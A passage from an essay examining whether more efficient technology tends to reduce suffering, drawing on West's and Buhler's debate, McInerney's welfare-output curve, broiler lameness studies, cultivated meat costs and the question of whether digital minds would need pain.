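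Self-interest may have played a part, since politicians may have gained votes from these causes and Britain may have had other reasons for policing the seas. But a politician can win votes by helping cattle only if some voters care about cattle for their own sake. People have also been readier to ban cruelty for fun than to give up cheap meat, as the lives of farmed animals suggest. So concern for the powerless exists, but it may be weak when acting on it is expensive.

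Buchanan and Powell don't think this concern will keep growing by itself. They argue that people become more hostile to outsiders when they face disease, scarcity or violent neighbours, and can be more generous when good institutions keep these dangers away. Efficient cooperation may therefore help the powerless indirectly, by making other people rich and safe enough to act on their compassion, but this can't work through an agent that has no compassion.

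## Whether more efficient methods cause less suffering

Efficiency, as well as compassion, may be able to help the powerless. If the cheapest way of doing something no longer involves a being that suffers, even people who care nothing about suffering will stop causing it. For example, replacing plough horses with tractors prevented a great deal of whipping, whether or not farmers cared about horses.

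Ben West based *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* on the idea that more efficient methods cause less suffering. He had expected humanity's future to be bad, mainly because of factory farming, until an acquaintance changed his mind in 2014.

### The steps of West's argument

1. People are generally lazy rather than evil.
2. So they will cause suffering in future only where it saves them effort.
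3. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering.
4. So as technology improves, people will move towards solutions without it.
5. People are also willing to make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. Technology will lower the effort required.
7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
8. So the future will be good.

Buhler points out that this combines two arguments. Argument A (steps 1 to 4) is that efficient methods will tend to be the kinder ones. Argument B (steps 5 and 6) is that kindness will come to require little enough sacrifice for most people to choose it. If A is right, efficient methods would tend to spare a pig suffering even if the farmer had no feelings about pigs, whereas B works only if the farmer, his customers or the voters care a little.

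The first step is roughly right about most people, but not all cruelty comes from laziness. One reader reminded West of centuries of religious torture, which took a lot of effort. West thought a desire for power explained such cases better than a desire for suffering as an end in itself, but the victims suffered either way. Another reader worried that people who love nature might, out of misguided kindness, spread wild animals to other planets, where many of the animals would starve or be eaten.

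The last two steps do not follow from A and B alone. If each being suffers a tenth as much but there are a hundred times as many beings, total suffering is ten times as great. The future could also improve steadily but level off while it still contains more misery than happiness. Tomasik added that a method that avoids suffering by avoiding consciousness also avoids happiness. A world run by unconscious machines might therefore be neither good nor bad.

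### McInerney's curve

West was originally pessimistic because the history of farming seems to contradict the claim that more efficient methods cause less suffering. Farmers used to let chickens outside at least some of the time, because birds without sunlight became short of vitamin D. Once farmers could add the vitamin to feed, they could keep birds indoors for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds together more tightly.

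The agricultural economist McInerney (2002), in *Animal welfare*, describes the general pattern with a curve relating an animal's welfare to what it produces. He drew the curve to illustrate his reasoning, not from measurements, so the numbers here are invented to show its shape.

| Point | How people treat the animal | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They leave it in the wild | 20 | 50 |
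| B | They feed it, shelter it and treat its diseases | 50 | 70 |
| E | They push it as far as most farmers and shoppers would like | 75 | 55 |
| D | They push it to the legal limit | 95 | 25 |
| C | They push it until it can't survive | 100 | 0 |

Between the wild state and point B, better care raises both output and welfare. People who say that kindness is profitable usually have this part of the curve in mind. *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, for instance, lists lower mortality, better health and higher prices among the ways good treatment can increase a farmer's profits.

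Beyond B, output rises only as welfare falls. McInerney concludes that if nobody valued the animals' welfare, it would be rational to farm as close to C as was prudent. The law forbids everything below D, and where most farms fall between D and B depends on what people are willing to pay for.

The same curve suggests that modest improvements in welfare require little loss of output. As farmers push an animal harder, each extra unit of output reduces its welfare by more than the one before. Moving from D back to E loses 20 units of output and gains 30 units of welfare, but going on from E to B would lose 25 more units of output and gain only 15 of welfare.

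Technology can also change the curve. A vaccine may improve both output and welfare. The vitamin supplement instead removed a penalty for bad treatment. Birds kept indoors fell ill, so even a selfish farmer had a reason to let them out until he could buy the vitamin. Similarly, cheap cameras made it profitable for Bruno to force Angela to work by lowering the cost of watching her.

### Faster-growing chickens

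Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, grow much faster than they used to. According to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a commercial bird of the type sold in 2001 weighed about 2.67 kilograms at 42 days. Birds from a line that breeders had left unchanged since 1957 weighed 0.54 kilograms at the same age and took more than 100 days to reach 1.8 kilograms.

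The newer birds also use feed more efficiently. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that a 1957 bird needed 2.85 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it gained over 56 days, while a 2005 bird needed 1.92. The same amount of feed produces almost 50% more chicken. But the birds' muscles have outgrown their hearts and lungs, which makes them more likely to develop ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen.

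Broilers also develop leg problems. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues sent trained vets to 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter. The vets watched about 51,000 birds walk and scored each from 0, for a normal gait, to 5, for a bird that couldn't stand. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 percent scored 3 or more, and 3.3 percent could barely walk or couldn't stand.

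Birds that score 3 or more are probably often in pain, since painkillers help lame birds walk better. *In pursuit of a better broiler* also cites evidence that lame birds choose feed containing painkillers.

Knowles and colleagues linked lameness mainly to fast growth. Birds walked better when they had more hours of darkness, during which they eat less, or when they ate whole wheat, which they digest more slowly. The researchers expected most remedies to reduce production, as McInerney's curve implies.

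But the differences between companies suggest that some of the lameness was avoidable. On the first visits, 8.5 percent of one producer's birds scored 3 or more, compared with 23 to 30 percent at the other four. The survey did not compare the companies' costs, so it can't show whether the healthier flocks were less profitable. All five companies volunteered to take part, so the survey may have missed the worst producers.

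Lameness is still a problem in broiler chickens. Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, review 57 publications and find that fast growth consistently raises the risk of lameness, though infection, diet and lack of exercise also contribute. They are more hopeful about breeding, since one programme improved several measures of leg health in commercial lines over 25 years. Genes that increase weight tend to worsen gait, but only moderately, so breeders can select for both weight and sound legs.

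#### What slower growth would cost

Studies comparing fast- and slow-growing breeds have generally found that the slower-growing birds walk better and are more active. A Danish study published in August 2026, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. But it examined birds that had died or that farmers had put down, so it provides little evidence about how well the survivors walked.

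Slower-growing birds are more expensive to raise. Fast-growing birds reach 2.2 kilograms in 34 or 35 days. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a bird that took 56 days to reach that weight would need 27 percent more energy from feed.

Suppose feed makes up two-thirds of the cost of raising a chicken, so that the extra feed adds 18 percent to that cost. If every other cost rose by about 60 percent, in line with the bird's longer life, total farm costs would rise by 38 percent. McInerney notes that farm costs make up at most half the shop price of milk and eggs, and less of the price of meat. The price of chicken would therefore rise by 19 percent at most.

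The same calculations suggest that breeders can't make birds grow much faster. Even at what seems to be the biological limit, birds would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner and use 8 percent less feed energy. That limit may keep welfare from getting much worse, but it doesn't reduce the extra cost of raising slower-growing birds.

### Replacing the animal

West answered that factory farming is only a stage. He expected that growing meat from cells, without an animal that can feel anything, would become more efficient than raising animals. If he is right, the last seventy years of chicken breeding are a poor guide to the next seventy years of meat production, just as studying better harnesses in 1850 would have been a poor way to predict tractors.

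Cultivated meat has become much cheaper since 2013, when the first hamburger made from it cost about 250,000 euros. Singapore allowed its sale in 2020 and the United States in 2023. But by the end of 2025 companies had sold it only in small quantities, mostly through a few restaurants and shops. One product that went on sale in a Singapore butcher's shop in 2024 cost 60 Singapore dollars a kilogram and contained 3 percent chicken cells, with the rest mostly plant protein.

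Estimates of the cost of making cultivated meat on a large scale vary widely. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird estimated 37 dollars a kilogram or more. In 2024 Pasitka and colleagues projected about 14 dollars a kilogram for a hypothetical factory. Wholesale chicken in the United States usually costs two or three dollars a kilogram.

Growing meat in steel tanks is difficult partly because the cells have no immune system, so the whole factory must be sterile, whereas a chicken fights off most germs by itself. An animal's body does many such jobs cheaply, but it also has the capacity to suffer.

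West also foresaw that people might oppose such meat because it seems unnatural. Italy banned its sale in 2023. Florida and Alabama followed in 2024, and five more American states passed permanent or temporary bans in 2025. A prediction based on efficiency can fail if people who benefit from the old method get the new one outlawed, much as Europe's emperors once resisted railways.

None of this refutes A, because West set no date, but it is weak support for a claim about what progress does by default. One of his readers observed that cultivated meat was started by people worried about animals rather than people looking for cheaper chicken, so if it replaces farming, some of the credit will belong to B.

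### Buhler's objection

Buhler accepts that more efficient methods have often involved less suffering, but thinks this was luck. Machines replaced horses and slaves because muscles are weak and bodies need food and sleep. If the horses had felt nothing, tractors would still have replaced them. Suffering didn't make the old methods inefficient, so the pattern is no reason to expect that future methods will avoid it.

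One reader replied that suffering does limit output, because beyond some point worse conditions injure and kill too many animals. Buhler answered that a farmer would have to meet chickens' physical needs even if they felt nothing. Suffering is a sign that those needs aren't being met. In animals, suffering and unmet physical needs usually go together, but they might not in a digital mind (a conscious computer program), which could suffer without becoming ill or dying.

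West answered with the example of quicksort, a well-known method for sorting lists. He said it was provably the most efficient one and was fairly confident that it doesn't suffer. A sorting program that did suffer would presumably be slower. He didn't claim to know whether the same holds for more complex programs, but he doubted that Buhler could be more than 90 percent confident that it doesn't.

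He was wrong about quicksort. It picks one item, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, then does the same with each side. For 1,000 items in random order, this takes about 10,986 comparisons on average, but unlucky picks can require 499,500. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 8,977. No method that works by comparing items can guarantee fewer than 8,530. Quicksort is popular because it often runs fast on real computers, not because anyone has proved it the best.

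The mistake doesn't affect his point, since merge sort presumably doesn't suffer either. The example shows that *some* tasks can be done efficiently without suffering. Buhler agreed, and found it plausible that suffering is usually an inefficient way to motivate a program, but he thought suffering might be useful for other things.

West and Buhler were also defending different claims. West thought the future would be bad overall only if most computation involved suffering, and a few examples couldn't show that. Buhler claimed only that the link between efficiency and kindness gives us no reason to expect a good future, not that the future would be bad.

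Before this exchange, West had already become less confident than he was in 2017. In a comment that Buhler quotes, he worried that the best paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, might be "really sad about the lack of paperclips".

### What suffering might be used for

#### Learning and motivation

Pain teaches a child not to touch a hot stove, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. Pain is clearly useful to creatures like us, but it is unclear whether a designed mind would need it.

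Many AI systems learn from rewards, which are numbers that measure how well a program is doing. Suppose a walking robot gets −10 whenever it falls and 0 otherwise. If we add 10 to every reward, it gets 0 for falling and 10 for staying up. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, to the long-run value of each of the robot's options. Their ranking doesn't change, so the best way to walk is the same.

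In this simple case, a learner needs rewards that differ, but none of them has to be negative. The result depends on the robot being unable to quit. If it could switch itself off and get 0 from then on, only the first set of rewards would give it a reason to do so. Nobody knows whether a learner ever feels such rewards, or whether a low positive reward would feel any better than a negative one.

Some philosophers hope to design minds motivated only by degrees of pleasure. Tomasik discusses this idea in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, on the site Reducing Suffering. He considers several reasons why evolution produced both feelings, but says he remains very confused. He also doubts that our robot descendants would build such minds out of kindness, even if it were possible.

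#### Threats

An agent can extort resources from others by threatening to cause suffering they want to prevent, and it can demand more from those who are more compassionate. If B would give up 20 units of resources to prevent the torture of a thousand digital minds, A can threaten to torture them and demand 19 units, even if A has no interest in those minds and would gain nothing by hurting them.

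If B gives in, nobody is tortured. But bargaining under threat sometimes fails, because one side misjudges the other or both have committed to incompatible demands, and A might then carry out the threat to protect its reputation. An efficient agent would make such threats only if it stood to gain from them, so B would do better to become known for never giving in.

#### Experiments and simulations

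Buhler takes the example of scientific experiments from Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of suffering on a vast scale. A researcher testing a treatment for depression needs a depressed subject. If she uses a simulated brain and edits out its misery, she has nothing to treat. Here the method depends on the suffering, so a more efficient laboratory might simply run more experiments.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a similar problem in reply to West. Someone who wants to play a character in a realistic historical world might find it easiest to fill that world with conscious people. Future computing power may be so great that even a rare hobby of this kind could cause enormous suffering. Wei Dai added that the easiest ways to motivate, punish or experiment on digital minds might involve suffering too.

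These examples are speculative, and all assume that computer programs can be conscious. But A is a claim about efficient methods in general, so examples like tractors and sorting programs aren't enough to support it. A is true of tasks that need only strength or calculation, once a machine can do them cheaply. It is probably false of tasks whose purpose requires a mind that suffers. We know too little about consciousness to say which kind of task will be more common.

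### Whether pleasure costs more than pain

If an efficient designer needs a mind with feelings, it may matter whether good feelings use more resources than bad ones. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines some computers built to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy and others built to produce the most pain. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient.

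A fatal injury feels worse than sex feels good, so people might expect pain to be stronger than pleasure in general. Shulman argues that evolution made the pain more intense because an animal that dies loses all its future chances to reproduce, while a single mating adds only a little to its reproductive success. A designer who wanted to maximise pleasure would have no such reason to make it weaker than pain.

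If he is right, a little kindness could do a lot of good. Suppose a civilisation spends 1 percent of its energy on producing pleasure and 0.2 percent on producing pain. If it produces both equally efficiently, there is five times as much pleasure as pain. Pain outweighs pleasure only if each unit of energy spent on pain produces more than five times as much of it as a unit spent on pleasure does of pleasure.

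The writer Gwern objected that a body can be broken in far more ways than it can be healthy, and that severe pain is easy to cause while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that these are facts about evolved bodies and needn't be true of artificial minds.

The philosopher Knutsson (2017) raises a deeper objection. He thinks we can't say whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient without knowing what counts as one unit of each, just as we couldn't for fear and pride. He also notes that Shulman leaves out the cost of designing and building the computers, which might be lower for pain.

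In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, Magnus Vinding questions whether the best pleasure could match the worst suffering. On some ancient and modern views, pleasure is only the absence of pain or unmet need, so no state is better than perfect contentment.

I think Knutsson's objection is strong enough that we shouldn't rely on Shulman's answer. But even if producing pleasure and pain took equal resources, that wouldn't support A. Efficiency would then be no reason to prefer either, and the choice would depend on what else someone wanted.

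### Happier workers

Research on people gives better evidence that good feelings can be efficient. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020) studied about 1,800 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres. Every week for six months, the workers got an email asking how happy they had felt and clicked on one of five faces. The researchers matched each worker's answers with their sales.

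Happy workers might sell more because happiness helps, or they might be happy because they had sold a lot. To separate these explanations, the researchers used the weather. Gloomy weather near a call centre made its workers less happy, but calls came from all over the country, so the local weather shouldn't have affected what customers wanted to buy.

According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023), a one-point rise in happiness increased sales by about 12 percent. The 2020 working paper had estimated 18 to 24 percent for a change of almost the same size, so the figure is uncertain. The effect was close to 20 percent for complicated calls that involved negotiating, and smaller for simple orders. The published version of *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* reports that happier workers mainly turned more of their calls into sales. They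 didn't come to work more often or take shorter breaks.

Another study found that US call centre workers in a better mood worked more slowly. It measured calls per hour instead of sales, and a cheerful worker may spend longer with each customer.

The British result supports A for work that depends on charm or patience. But the most common answer in the survey was the saddest face. The large company had a strong incentive to increase sales, yet it had not made its workers happy, perhaps because it didn't know that doing so would be profitable, or because it would have cost too much.

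Suppose each sale a worker makes earns her company 20 pounds, and a one-point rise in her happiness brings three more sales a week. The company's interest in sales then gives it a reason to spend up to 60 pounds a week on that rise. It would have no such reason to spend 80 pounds a week, even if the worker valued the change at 200.

### Paying a little to avoid suffering

B only requires kindness to be cheap, not profitable. Buhler tentatively accepts B, although he considers it fairly weak on its own. West supports it by noting that some people give up meat or pay more for slave-free chocolate, while no large group pays extra for cruelty. If avoiding cruelty keeps getting cheaper, more people should be willing to do it.

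The University of Reading's *Higher animal welfare brings home the bacon for UK farmers* reports that concern for animals influences the purchases of about two-thirds of British household food shoppers. Farmers often complain that people say they care about animals and then choose the cheapest meat. McInerney replies that some people do pay for animal welfare, and that those who don't evidently value it less than the money. He nevertheless opposes leaving welfare standards to the market, because rich shoppers would have more say than poor ones and vegetarians would have none.

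Competition can also put groups that try to prevent suffering at a disadvantage. Suppose two groups settle new territory. One grows by 5 percent a year, while the other uses a small share of its resources to prevent suffering and grows by 4.5 percent. If they start out equal, the first group will be 2.6 times as large as the second after 200 years. A law that binds both groups removes this disadvantage, but only if someone can enforce it.

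The most serious problem for B is that technology may make suffering beings cheaper to create as well as cheaper to protect. If it costs 1 unit to protect each of 10 animals, the total is 10 units. If progress cuts the cost to 0.1 units per being but people create 1,000 digital minds, the total rises to 100 units, and people who were willing to pay 10 might not pay that much.

B still seems to me the better of the two arguments, because it doesn't depend on guesses about which future methods will require suffering. For chickens, it depends on shoppers or voters accepting a price rise of perhaps a fifth. But it doesn't help beings under the control of an agent that gives their suffering no weight, since such an agent wouldn't give up even a tenth of a unit to prevent it.
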